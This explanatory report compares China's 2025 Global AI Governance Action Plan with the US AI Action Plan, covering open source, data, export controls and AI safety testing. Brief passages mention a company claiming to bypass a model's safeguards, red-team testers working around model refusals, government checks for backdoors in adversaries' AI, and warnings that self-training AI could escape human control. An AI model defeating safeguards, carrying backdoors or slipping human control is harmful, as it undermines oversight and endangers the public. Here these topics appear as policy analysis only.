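# China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

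## What the plan is, who issued it and what force it has

The Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) is a Chinese proposal for how countries should develop, share and govern artificial intelligence. The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai published it on 26 July 2025. It is about four pages long and has a preamble and thirteen points, on topics from data centres and open-source software to safety testing and the United Nations. Three days earlier, the White House had published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the US plan), a much longer document with a different purpose, and commentators have compared the two since.

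### The conference and the speech

WAIC, which Shanghai has held every year since 2018, combines a trade fair, a research congress and a diplomatic meeting. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2025) listed ten hosts for the 2025 edition, including the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the internet regulator and the city itself. More than 800 companies exhibited, and ministers and diplomats met next door in a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance".

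The event has drawn more senior leaders over time. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap by a Beijing AI safety organization, notes that nobody as senior as the premier had attended before 2024. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote in person for the first time, which Arcesati, in *Forum*, counted among his most significant public interventions on AI.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, gave the opening speech in 2025. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li listed machine hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and AI proliferation among the risks that worried people. He called global AI governance fragmented and asked countries to agree on a common framework. The main news was a proposal for a world AI cooperation organization, which later became WAICO. Concordia AI, whose staff attended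 the speech, found Li's main messages very similar to those of the year before.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists the Action Plan as the last of five launches at the opening ceremony, after a new governance centre, a collection of case studies, an open-source initiative and a disaster-warning system called MAZU.

### Six principles and thirteen points

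The English text is on the foreign ministry's website, with a time stamp of five minutes to midnight on the same day: China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). In the preamble the drafters describe AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and ask "all parties" to act on six principles:

- AI for good and in the service of humanity
- respect for national sovereignty
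- alignment with development goals
- safety and controllability
- fairness and inclusiveness
- open cooperation

The thirteen points follow, each a paragraph long. In brief, they cover:

1. Opportunities: worldwide adoption of AI, with everyone from governments to individual citizens taking part.
2. Innovation: joint research platforms and fewer technology barriers.
3. Industry: AI in factories, hospitals, schools and farming.
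4. Infrastructure: clean power, networks, data centres and computing power.
5. Open source: cross-border communities and shared technical resources.
6. Data: better data sets, with protection for privacy.
7. Energy and environment: efficiency standards and low-power computing.
8. Standards: common norms through the international standards bodies.
9. Public sector: governments as early users of reliable AI.
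10. Safety: risk assessment, testing and emergency response.
11. The United Nations: carrying out the Global Digital Compact.
12. Capacity building: help for developing countries with skills, infrastructure and institutions.
13. Participation: forums where companies, researchers and officials can talk.

### Where the text came from

Little of this was new in July 2025. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, told the delegates in Shanghai that the blueprint was Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. China reprinted the full Initiative, along with the Action Plan and its other forerunners, in a submission to a UN panel, UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025). The Initiative's eleven proposals include respect for other countries' sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI whatever a country's size or social system, testing by level of risk,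 human control over AI at all times, and a stronger voice for developing countries. The Action Plan echoes all of these to some degree.

In 2023 the Chinese government also opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and breaking up the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase is Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls. The Action Plan does not use the word "oppose". Its closest equivalent is a wish, in point 2, to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also omits a 2023 passage asking major countries to be prudent with military AI. These changes make the text milder and probably easier for a third country to welcome without seeming to take sides against Washington.

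Two Chinese-sponsored texts of 2024 came in between, and the drafters borrowed from both. WAIC issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance on 4 July, and the government followed with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan on 27 September. The Capacity-Building plan is the source of the aim of helping the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) to "truly access" AI, and of the idea of a global platform for sharing data. The Declaration had already described data as nourishment for AI, in the same Chinese words.

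The Action Plan also builds on a UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the Compact as a road map for global digital cooperation. It is a political agreement, not a treaty. The Action Plan's preamble states that its purpose is to deliver on the Compact's commitments, and point 11 has the Compact in its title. This helps China because other governments had already agreed to the Compact.

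### Who stands behind it

The published text has no signatures or list of countries. Chinese accounts differ slightly on who issued it. According to the foreign ministry's page, the conference "published" the plan. China Daily wrote that the conference "adopted" it, and Ma thanked "all countries for their contributions to its adoption". Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025), a report on a state media site, credits the release to the foreign ministry.

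None of these accounts describes a vote or a negotiation, so "adopted" may not mean that the foreign delegations decided anything. Basu found ten months later that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push on AI. It is safest to describe the plan as a Chinese government text issued in the conference's name.

On 30 July, Fu, China's permanent representative to the United Nations, then asked the Secretary-General to circulate the plan as a General Assembly document (Fu, 2025, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*). Fu presented it as further follow-up to the Global Digital Compact and filed it under agenda item 13, which covers the follow-up to major UN conferences on economic and social matters. The UN issued it the next day as document A/79/980.

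That number gives the plan no additional force, since any member state can ask for a letter and its annex to be circulated this way. Circulation puts the text on record and before every delegation, but the Assembly does not vote on it and takes on no obligation. When China submitted the plan again in November 2025, to the panel of the UN's science and technology commission, UNCTAD (the UN's trade and development body) printed a disclaimer on the cover saying that the views were the contributor's and not necessarily the UN's.

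The Action Plan therefore binds nobody, China included. It also has no implementing body, no budget and no deadline.

Concordia AI reached the same conclusion within days. Its analysts saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but called its practical impact uncertain, because it was published under WAIC's name and not directly by the central government, and because nobody had publicly identified a government body or mechanism to carry it out.

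The second reason is the better one. A premier opened the conference, a deputy foreign minister presented the plan and an ambassador took it to the UN, so there is little doubt that it states the government's position. In July 2026 the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, was still telling the press that China had "advanced the implementation" of the plan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). But stating a position does not assign work to any department. Chinese departments do sometimes issue such texts in their own names. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, and other departments jointly issued a separate plan on AI cooperation, which Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reported from the next year's WAIC.

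### What the verbs commit anyone to

The plan's wording is consistent with its non-binding status. The phrase "we need to" appears 26 times in the English version, while "shall" and "we will" never appear. It is also unclear who "we" are. Most of the same sentences have no subject in the Chinese version, as is common in Chinese official prose, so the English translators had to supply one.

The plan uses verbs such as "call for", "encourage", "support", "advocate" and "explore". In point 6, for example, the drafters want to "explore the construction of a global mechanism/platform for data sharing", which a government could do by sending two officials to a seminar on the subject. Liang (2025), in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, counted "13 concrete actions" in the plan, but these are closer to 13 headings.

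The Action Plan is less specific than China's capacity-building plan of September 2024, in which the government promised ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. That promise can be checked because it has an actor, a number and a date. No sentence in the Action Plan has all three. The closest are in point 11, which backs two specific UN bodies (a scientific panel and a global dialogue), and point 12, which encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure and joint laboratories with developing countries. Those leading countries include China and the United States. The United States had just published a very different plan.

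### The US plan: instructions to one government

The US plan dates from 23 July 2025. According to the White House (2025), it contains over 90 federal policy actions for the administration to take "in the coming weeks and months". They fall under three pillars: faster innovation at home; building data centres, chip plants and power supply in the United States; and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security abroad. The plan is not itself an executive order, as AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes, but three executive orders came out with it.

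The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists its measures under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and many items begin with the agency in charge. The Federal Communications Commission is to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and two Commerce Department bureaus are to study AI's effect on jobs, using data they already collect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that evaluates AI models, is to host meetings on testing methods at least twice a year.

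"Recommended" is also a soft word, and some items, such as the one on rewriting federal procurement guidelines, name no lead agency. Still, the agencies answer to the president whose administration wrote the list. The Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page says that one of the department's agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, appears in a large number of the actions. A journalist or a member of Congress can ask that agency a year later what it has done, whereas the Chinese plan has no equivalent body to ask.

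The Action Plan is an appeal to all countries, while most of the US plan was written for American agencies, so some popular comparisons are unfair to both. The US plan looks inward-looking beside the Chinese one partly because of this difference in audience. The Action Plan looks vague beside the US plan partly because China keeps its domestic AI strategy in other papers, as Mok (2025) observed in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*.

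### Three days apart

Mok thought Beijing might have released its plan just after Washington's by coincidence, and the dates support that reading. The conference organizers had made their dates public by 25 June, in a notice inviting journalists to register (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, *2025世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议记者报名通道开启!*, 2025). WAIC had also issued a governance text the previous July, so another was to be expected. According to AI Law Wiki, an executive order of 23 January 2025 gave US officials 180 days to produce a plan. That deadline fell on 22 July, and the White House published its plan the next day.

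China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not confirm until 24 July, the day after the US plan appeared, that Li would speak (*Li Qiang to Attend the 2025 World AI Conference*, 2025). This is thin evidence of a late decision, because Li had also opened the 2024 conference.

No public record shows when the drafters finished the text, and they may have changed a line or two after reading the American plan. The reused wording does not settle the timing, because reused sentences can be assembled quickly, but it does show that the main positions were at least ten months old when the White House published its plan.

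## AI as an international public good: infrastructure, open source and data

### "Is" and "can also be"

The Action Plan's best-known phrase differs between its two official languages. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese text, which Huanqiu carried in full, uses 也可以是 ("can also be") instead of "is". This claim is weaker and much easier to defend because it states only a possibility, which depends on what governments and companies choose to share.

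In economics, a public good has two properties: one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can easily shut others out. A lighthouse is the textbook example. AI consists of different things, most of which lack at least one of these properties.

| Part of AI | Does one user's use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut others out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published model weights | No | Hardly, once copies are in circulation |
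| A model behind an online service | Somewhat, since each request takes up chips | Yes, at any moment |
| Chips and data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes |
| Private data | No | Yes, by keeping it secret |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Copying them costs almost nothing and the developer cannot recall the copies, so open weights are close to a public good. But the developer can withhold the next version, and users need chips and power to run a large model.

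Computing power for AI is unevenly spread. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. That leaves about a tenth for all other countries. The count excludes smaller machines, which matter less for training the largest models.

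### Computing power and energy

Point 4 of the Action Plan calls for a "unified computing power standard system" but does not define it. The system would presumably set common ways to measure what a data centre can do and to connect machines from different makers, so that customers could move work between them. This would benefit small countries that rent from several suppliers. It would also benefit Chinese chipmakers, whose customers often have to rework software written for chips from Nvidia, the American market leader.

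Point 4 also backs AI development in line with "national conditions". This lets a country set its own priorities, but it also lets a government cite those conditions to block a foreign service, or a donor cite them to offer a country less than it asked for.

Point 7 proposes joint energy and water efficiency standards, which would define how much electricity and cooling water a data centre should need for a given amount of computing. It also includes low-power chips and efficient algorithms. It proposes no ceiling on total consumption, so a country could meet every standard while its data centres used more power each year. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?*, a comparison of the Chinese and US plans, mentions critics who consider "sustainable" AI a paradox at the present speed of construction.

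The White House was blunter in the US plan, promising to "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" and to build as fast as possible. The plan's measures include exempting routine data-centre work from full environmental review, opening federal land for construction, and keeping existing power plants from closing early. It also favours new geothermal and nuclear power.

The Chinese and US governments both want far more infrastructure, and American officials cite the growth of China's grid as a reason to build quickly. The US measures cover only construction in the United States, under laws administered by named agencies. The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for construction worldwide without specifying who will pay for it.

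### Open source

The two plans are most alike on open source. Point 5 of the Action Plan supports cross-border open-source communities, in which developers in different countries maintain shared software or models in public. It also calls for safety guidelines for these communities and an "open-source compliance system", which would probably consist of rules and checks on licences and copyright, so that a company reusing someone's code knows what it may do with it.

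The main qualifier is at the end of the point, which calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define "sensitive", so each government can decide what the word covers. The plan also lists technical documentation and API documentation (the instructions for connecting other software to a system) among the materials to share, but a company can publish all of its API documentation without releasing the model itself.

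The White House also backed open-weight models in the US plan, partly because they could become worldwide standards in business and research and so have "geostrategic value". It wants leading open models "founded on American values" but lets developers decide whether to release them. Its practical support is mostly an effort to make computing power cheaper for start-ups and academics through spot and forward markets like those for commodities.

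China shares this geostrategic motive, though a Chinese report expresses it less frankly. In a chapter on China's public goods, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), which a Fudan University team prepared for WAIC 2026, describes open-source ecosystems as "a core advantage for Chinese enterprises going global".

### Data

Point 6 calls for the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data". "Lawful" makes the free flow subject to each country's own laws, including any against sending data abroad, and "orderly" leaves room for officials to supervise cross-border transfers. A government could therefore block every transfer of medical records and still claim to comply with this wording.

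The Action Plan proposes exploring a global data-sharing platform, but does not say who would run it or whether it would be a repository, a catalogue or only a set of rules. Its call for more diverse training data is more practical, since models do badly in languages with little text online.

American officials treat data as a "national strategic asset" and want the United States to have the world's largest and best scientific datasets. Their plan would require federally funded researchers to disclose the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets" that AI models use in their work. Both countries' plans thus exempt sensitive material, though the American one at least specifies who must disclose. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Mark Scott thought the two countries could build mutually accessible datasets in fields such as public health and biotechnology, as they had done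 before.

### Capacity building, exports and chip controls

Capacity building in point 12 covers infrastructure projects, joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and "supply-demand matchmaking events", which are in effect trade fairs. The point does not distinguish gifts from loans or sales, so a Chinese company selling a data centre at full price could count as capacity building.

The US plan openly promotes sales of American AI abroad. The Commerce Department is to collect proposals from industry groups for "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank are to help close the deals. The offer is open to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", a condition that China's Action Plan does not set.

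Chip export controls are the other half of the American policy. The White House wanted officials to explore location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling. It also wanted them to extend controls to the component systems of chipmaking machines. Allies that sell products American firms are barred from selling would face secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington control foreign goods made with American technology.

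The White House's stated aim is to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Free-riding means enjoying a public good without paying for it, which leads private suppliers to produce too little. China's plan, by contrast, is meant to let poorer countries benefit whether or not they contributed. Companies now pay to train freely available models for as long as it suits their business, and neither plan explains who should pay for the next generation.

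In practice, the United States has also been less strict than the plan. Just Security notes that in 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

### The case for sharing, and where it is weakest

Yao makes the fullest case for the Chinese position. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

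1. A few countries and companies hold most of the world's computing power, data and models.
2. Countries without them will remain suppliers of data, buyers of services and followers of other people's rules.
3. Open models, together with help on infrastructure and skills, let those countries build systems of their own at a price they can afford.
4. Leading countries can give this help without making the recipients dependent on them.

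If all four premises are true, leading countries have a good reason to treat AI as a public good. The UN panel's figures support the first. The second is a forecast, though a plausible one. The panel, too, attributed the AI divide to unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access.

There is decent evidence for the third. A Ugandan team used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, a model that covers 31 of the country's languages. Yao also reports more than a billion downloads of Qwen models from the sharing platform Hugging Face by February 2026, and over 200,000 derivative models. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since automated systems can fetch the same file many times. The Ugandan case is better evidence because the team built something new with Qwen.

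Only the fourth premise is disputed. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, argues that Chinese technology and Chinese diplomacy reinforce each other. Thibaut's example is Huawei's "AI in a Box", a ready-made system for governments. Such offers often come with financial incentives for both the buyer and the Chinese company, and with training that promotes Chinese approaches to governing technology. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats build coalitions of developing countries at the UN. On this account, the recipient gets a useful product and gradually acquires reasons to vote with Beijing.

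Yao replies that China's projects should carry no exclusive clauses, so that partners stay free to use other countries' technology. The aim, Yao adds, should be "capacity co-building", in which the partner ends up with its own engineers, data rules and computing facilities. These are recommendations for China rather than findings about existing contracts. Yao also concedes much of the point, warning that a country that joins one technological ecosystem may find it hard to leave, and expecting infrastructure projects to bring developing countries' interests closer to China's.

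A better reply is that countries can switch between open models. Singapore's national AI programme built the latest version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, having previously used Meta's Llama. A country that can replace an American base model with a Chinese one can presumably also switch back. Dependence is therefore a smaller worry with open weights than with data centres, cloud contracts and chips, where changing supplier means buying again. Thibaut's criticism also applies to the US plan, which Thibaut reads as an attempt to create dependence on American products.

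Iria Puyosa, also of the Atlantic Council, objects to the data provisions. Puyosa writes that when Chinese officials ask for "secure" or "orderly" data flows, they often want to keep data under state control. Many African governments and members of the BRICS group of emerging economies also want this control, so the wording may appeal to them. Digital rights organizations in Africa and Latin America often criticize state control because governments can use citizens' data for surveillance and repression.

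Defenders of the Chinese approach can point to local clouds and locally run models, which keep a country's data out of foreign hands. Yao lists several, including a "sovereign cloud" in Cambodia that runs on Huawei technology. They are a good answer to fears of foreign companies or spies. But Puyosa worries about the citizen's own government, and a sovereign cloud does nothing to address that threat and may make it worse.

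### What China did next

China's first follow-up to the Action Plan was an international version of "AI Plus", its domestic programme for putting AI into existing industries. The government issued this AI Plus cooperation initiative later in 2025 and presented it as another way of making AI a public good.

On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a plan covering eight areas. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power, open source, applications and talent among them. The plan's main verb is still "encourage", and China Daily's account gives no budget or targets. The commission also released ten case studies of Chinese AI projects abroad.

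*From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing security-studies centre, reports that China offered developing countries 5,000 training places at WAIC 2026. This would be a large increase. China's third AI capacity-building workshop, in October 2025, had 38 participants from 21 countries, so filling 5,000 places would take about 130 workshops of that size. Online courses would be quicker but would probably teach less.

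The disaster-warning system MAZU may come nearest to a public good in the economist's sense, because one country's use of a storm forecast doesn't leave less for its neighbours. Yao reports that by April 2026 the Chinese weather service had installed it in seven countries and supported online use in more than 40. Yao also admits that some Chinese platforms and projects still need to be tested in continued operation to see how effective they are.

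The United States focused on supply chains through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative launched in December 2025 that covers semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the first funding round is expected to include three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs service.

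### Both governments restrict access

In June 2026 the US government showed how easily a government can shut foreigners out of an AI model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that export controls now applied to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered everywhere outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards.

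Anthropic switched both models off for all users a day later. The US government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The ban lasted 18 days, but it damaged the argument for buying American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry thought the ban would increase the desire for "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it relies on (*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, 2026). By Kerry's count, some 46 governments were already funding about 135 AI sovereignty projects.

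In the administration's defence, the US plan also calls for officials to balance the spread of advanced AI against national security. But it distinguishes allies from adversaries, and the June order did not. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* reports that Lutnick later proposed privileged access for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit. His proposal would restore the distinction.

China was considering its own limits on overseas access to its AI models. On 8 July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nine days later, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) that countries must encourage open source. Some observers thought this settled the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*,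 disagreed because Xi's next point was about security and control. He concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with open source.

A partial answer came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it:

- Foreigners may go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs.
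- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, stays outside the controls.
- Companies that put models containing restricted technology on servers abroad come under the controls.
- New open-source exports get simplified licensing.

Some technologies may not be exported at all. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and designs for certain advanced AI chips. The state-run paper quotes analysts who say the list will not hinder exchange, since companies can still export restricted items if they follow the rules. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

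This draft comes closest so far to defining the "non-sensitive" technology in point 5. Washington's ban stopped people from using two named models, whereas Beijing's draft does not restrict online use but regulates the transfer of the technology itself, the step that makes a model something like a public good. Little will change if officials approve open releases automatically, but if they begin to refuse some, the Action Plan's promise will cover only the releases they approve.

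Early signs suggest a permissive approach. Exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules by early December.

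### Malaysia: Chinese chips, Chinese models, local data

Malaysia combines Chinese AI infrastructure and open models with local control of data. Yao calls it the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign full-stack AI ecosystem". A Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. A national model-as-a-service platform and a national laboratory, Z·UM AI Lab, have adapted Z.ai's open models for local use and designed the system to keep data under Malaysian control. Local applications include NurAI, which builds on Chinese open models and gives compliance advice on Islamic law, finance and healthcare.

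Malaysia has more sovereignty over some layers of this system than others. It can keep and modify the weights it has already downloaded, whatever the Chinese or American government decides. An American order like the one of June 2026 would not disable them, and neither would the Chinese draft, which exempts technology that is already public. Malaysian engineers also keep what they have learned from adapting the models.

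Malaysia has gained a good deal from the Chinese offer, but it can count on keeping only the parts it was free to copy. It has to buy the chips, which wear out, and their makers can stop selling replacements or updating the software. Chinese companies may go on publishing new models, but under the draft rules they may need a licence first. Malaysia could move its applications to an American or European open model, as Singapore moved from Llama to Qwen. It could also replace the hardware, though that would be harder.

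## Safety: risk testing, graded controls and common standards

A country that runs someone else's model, as Malaysia does, needs a way to tell whether the model is safe. The Action Plan deals with this mainly in point 10, with related measures in points 5, 8, 9 and 12. Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security, which helps explain why point 10 covers personal data as well as research into how models work.

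### What the plan asks for

Point 10 contains six main measures on AI itself:

- "Timely risk assessment": working out what harm a system could do and how likely it is. The drafters do not say whether "timely" means before release.
- "Categorized and tiered management": sorting systems by type or use, and then by how much harm they could do. A film recommender would get light treatment and a system that controls a power grid would get strict treatment. The drafters only want to "explore" this and propose no tiers.
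- A testing and evaluation system, which would supply evidence for the assessments. Testers might, for example, ask a model for help with a cyberattack and score the answers.
- Shared information about threats, and emergency response. If one company finds a trick that defeats the safeguards of many models, the others need to hear about it quickly. Concordia AI reads this as a proposal for a global framework.
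- More spending on research, including research on interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The drafters give no amount.
- Traceability: records or hidden marks that let an investigator link an output to the service that produced it. They would help to catch a fraudster who uses deepfakes, and could also help a government find the author of a satirical video.

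Point 5 adds "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities". These could cover testing and documentation before release but would do little afterwards, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Point 9 calls for regular safety assessments of AI in public services such as hospitals, schools and transport. Under a very similar measure in the US plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidance for federal agencies that evaluate their own AI systems. Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" as part of their help for developing countries.

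The plan sets no capability thresholds, which are test results that require a developer to add safeguards or stop. It names no catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control. It provides for no inspections and gives developers no specific duties. The word "developers" occurs once in the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in point 13, which encourages them to keep in touch with researchers and officials.

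Chinese experts were discussing these risks in Shanghai that same week. According to Concordia AI, Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, a state-affiliated research academy, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, said that AI that controls its own training could exceed human control. Chinese and foreign scientists also signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for verifiable red lines. The drafters may have left thresholds out of the plan because these would have needed negotiation, above all with the United States.

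### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for common technical standards in point 8 and names three organizations to work through. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments but in which companies also take part, writes recommendations for communications networks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national standards bodies, one per country, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI. One of its standards, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should manage the risks of its AI systems, and a company can pay an auditor to certify that it complies.

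These standards are voluntary, but they can become binding through procurement or law. A city buying hospital software can limit bids to certified companies. A parliament can require "adequate testing" and let regulators treat compliance with a standard as proof, which is roughly how the European Union's AI Act uses European standards. World Trade Organization rules also generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so the engineers who write a standard can end up deciding which products hospitals in other countries may buy.

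Governments care who sits on standards committees. In the US plan, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in standards bodies to counter "authoritarian influence". The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for industry to help write standards faster, and Chinese companies would be among those helping.

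China already uses standards this way at home. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, lists four main standards for generative AI. The one on labelling AI-generated content has been mandatory since 1 September 2025, and the other three are formally only recommended. But China also has a compulsory system for registering and testing models, which *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes as working together with technical standards. A company that wants to register its model therefore has good reason to follow the recommended standards.

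Other Chinese documents are only advisory. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) reports that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications in May 2026, and that the guidelines create no new rules.

### A model tested in one country and used in another

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai tests a Chinese model and finds that it gives no useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. A hospital group in Brazil wants to use the model. Under mutual recognition, the Brazilian regulator would accept the Shanghai result instead of repeating the test. This would save money, and a country with few specialists might have no other way to get models tested.

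The regulator would first need to know what "no useful help" means. The result depends on the questions, the software tools the model could use and how hard the testers tried to get around its refusals. A test in Chinese and English is also weak evidence of how the model responds in Portuguese. Both countries would therefore need the same tests, or at least comparable ones. The Action Plan offers a start toward common tests through the standards bodies in point 8 and the "widely recognized safety governance framework" in point 10.

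Access is a harder problem, because a tester who uses only the public version of a model sees it with its safeguards on and cannot tell how dangerous it would be without them. Under agreements of May 2026, developers may give the American evaluation office, CAISI, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Few companies would give such a version to a dozen foreign governments, and the Action Plan does not call for it. The problem mostly disappears with an open-weight model, because Brazil could download it and do its own tests. But if a supplier then retrained the model on hospital records, the Shanghai result might no longer apply.

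Testers have reason to keep their questions secret, because developers can train a model on published ones, which makes the scores meaningless, and because some questions about pathogens are dangerous in themselves. Developers also don't want to reveal how they built the model. The plan mentions patents and software copyright in point 9 but does not address confidential testing.

Finally, Brazil would have to trust a Shanghai laboratory to report a bad result about a Chinese company. For goods such as toys and electrical equipment, countries build trust in each other's laboratories through accreditation. A national body checks a laboratory against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and accreditation bodies abroad accept its decision. The Action Plan could have proposed the same for AI testing laboratories, since it already names the two organizations that publish the standard. However, accreditation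 is better at showing that a laboratory is competent than at showing that it could defy its own government.

The plan therefore meets part of the first requirement and very little of the other three. Mutual recognition between China and the United States would be harder still, because the two governments want different answers to some questions. Sheehan notes that China's early AI rules were about controlling information online. Under the US plan, CAISI is to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. A model's refusal to discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square could pass a Chinese test and fail an American one. Recognition is more realistic for tests such as the one on pathogens, where both governments want the model to refuse.

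### American testing: named risks, secret thresholds

The US plan is more specific about dangers. CAISI is to work with developers and other agencies to evaluate the most capable models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Officials are also to check adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is to lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Other items add AI to the government's plans for handling cyber incidents and set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats.

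Much of this overlaps with point 10. The main differences are that the American list includes named risks but has no general system of graded controls. Neither plan makes testing compulsory for developers.

CAISI has relied on agreements with companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026 and cover tests before and after release.

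President Trump went further on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It works in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified way of measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models reach that threshold.
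3. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

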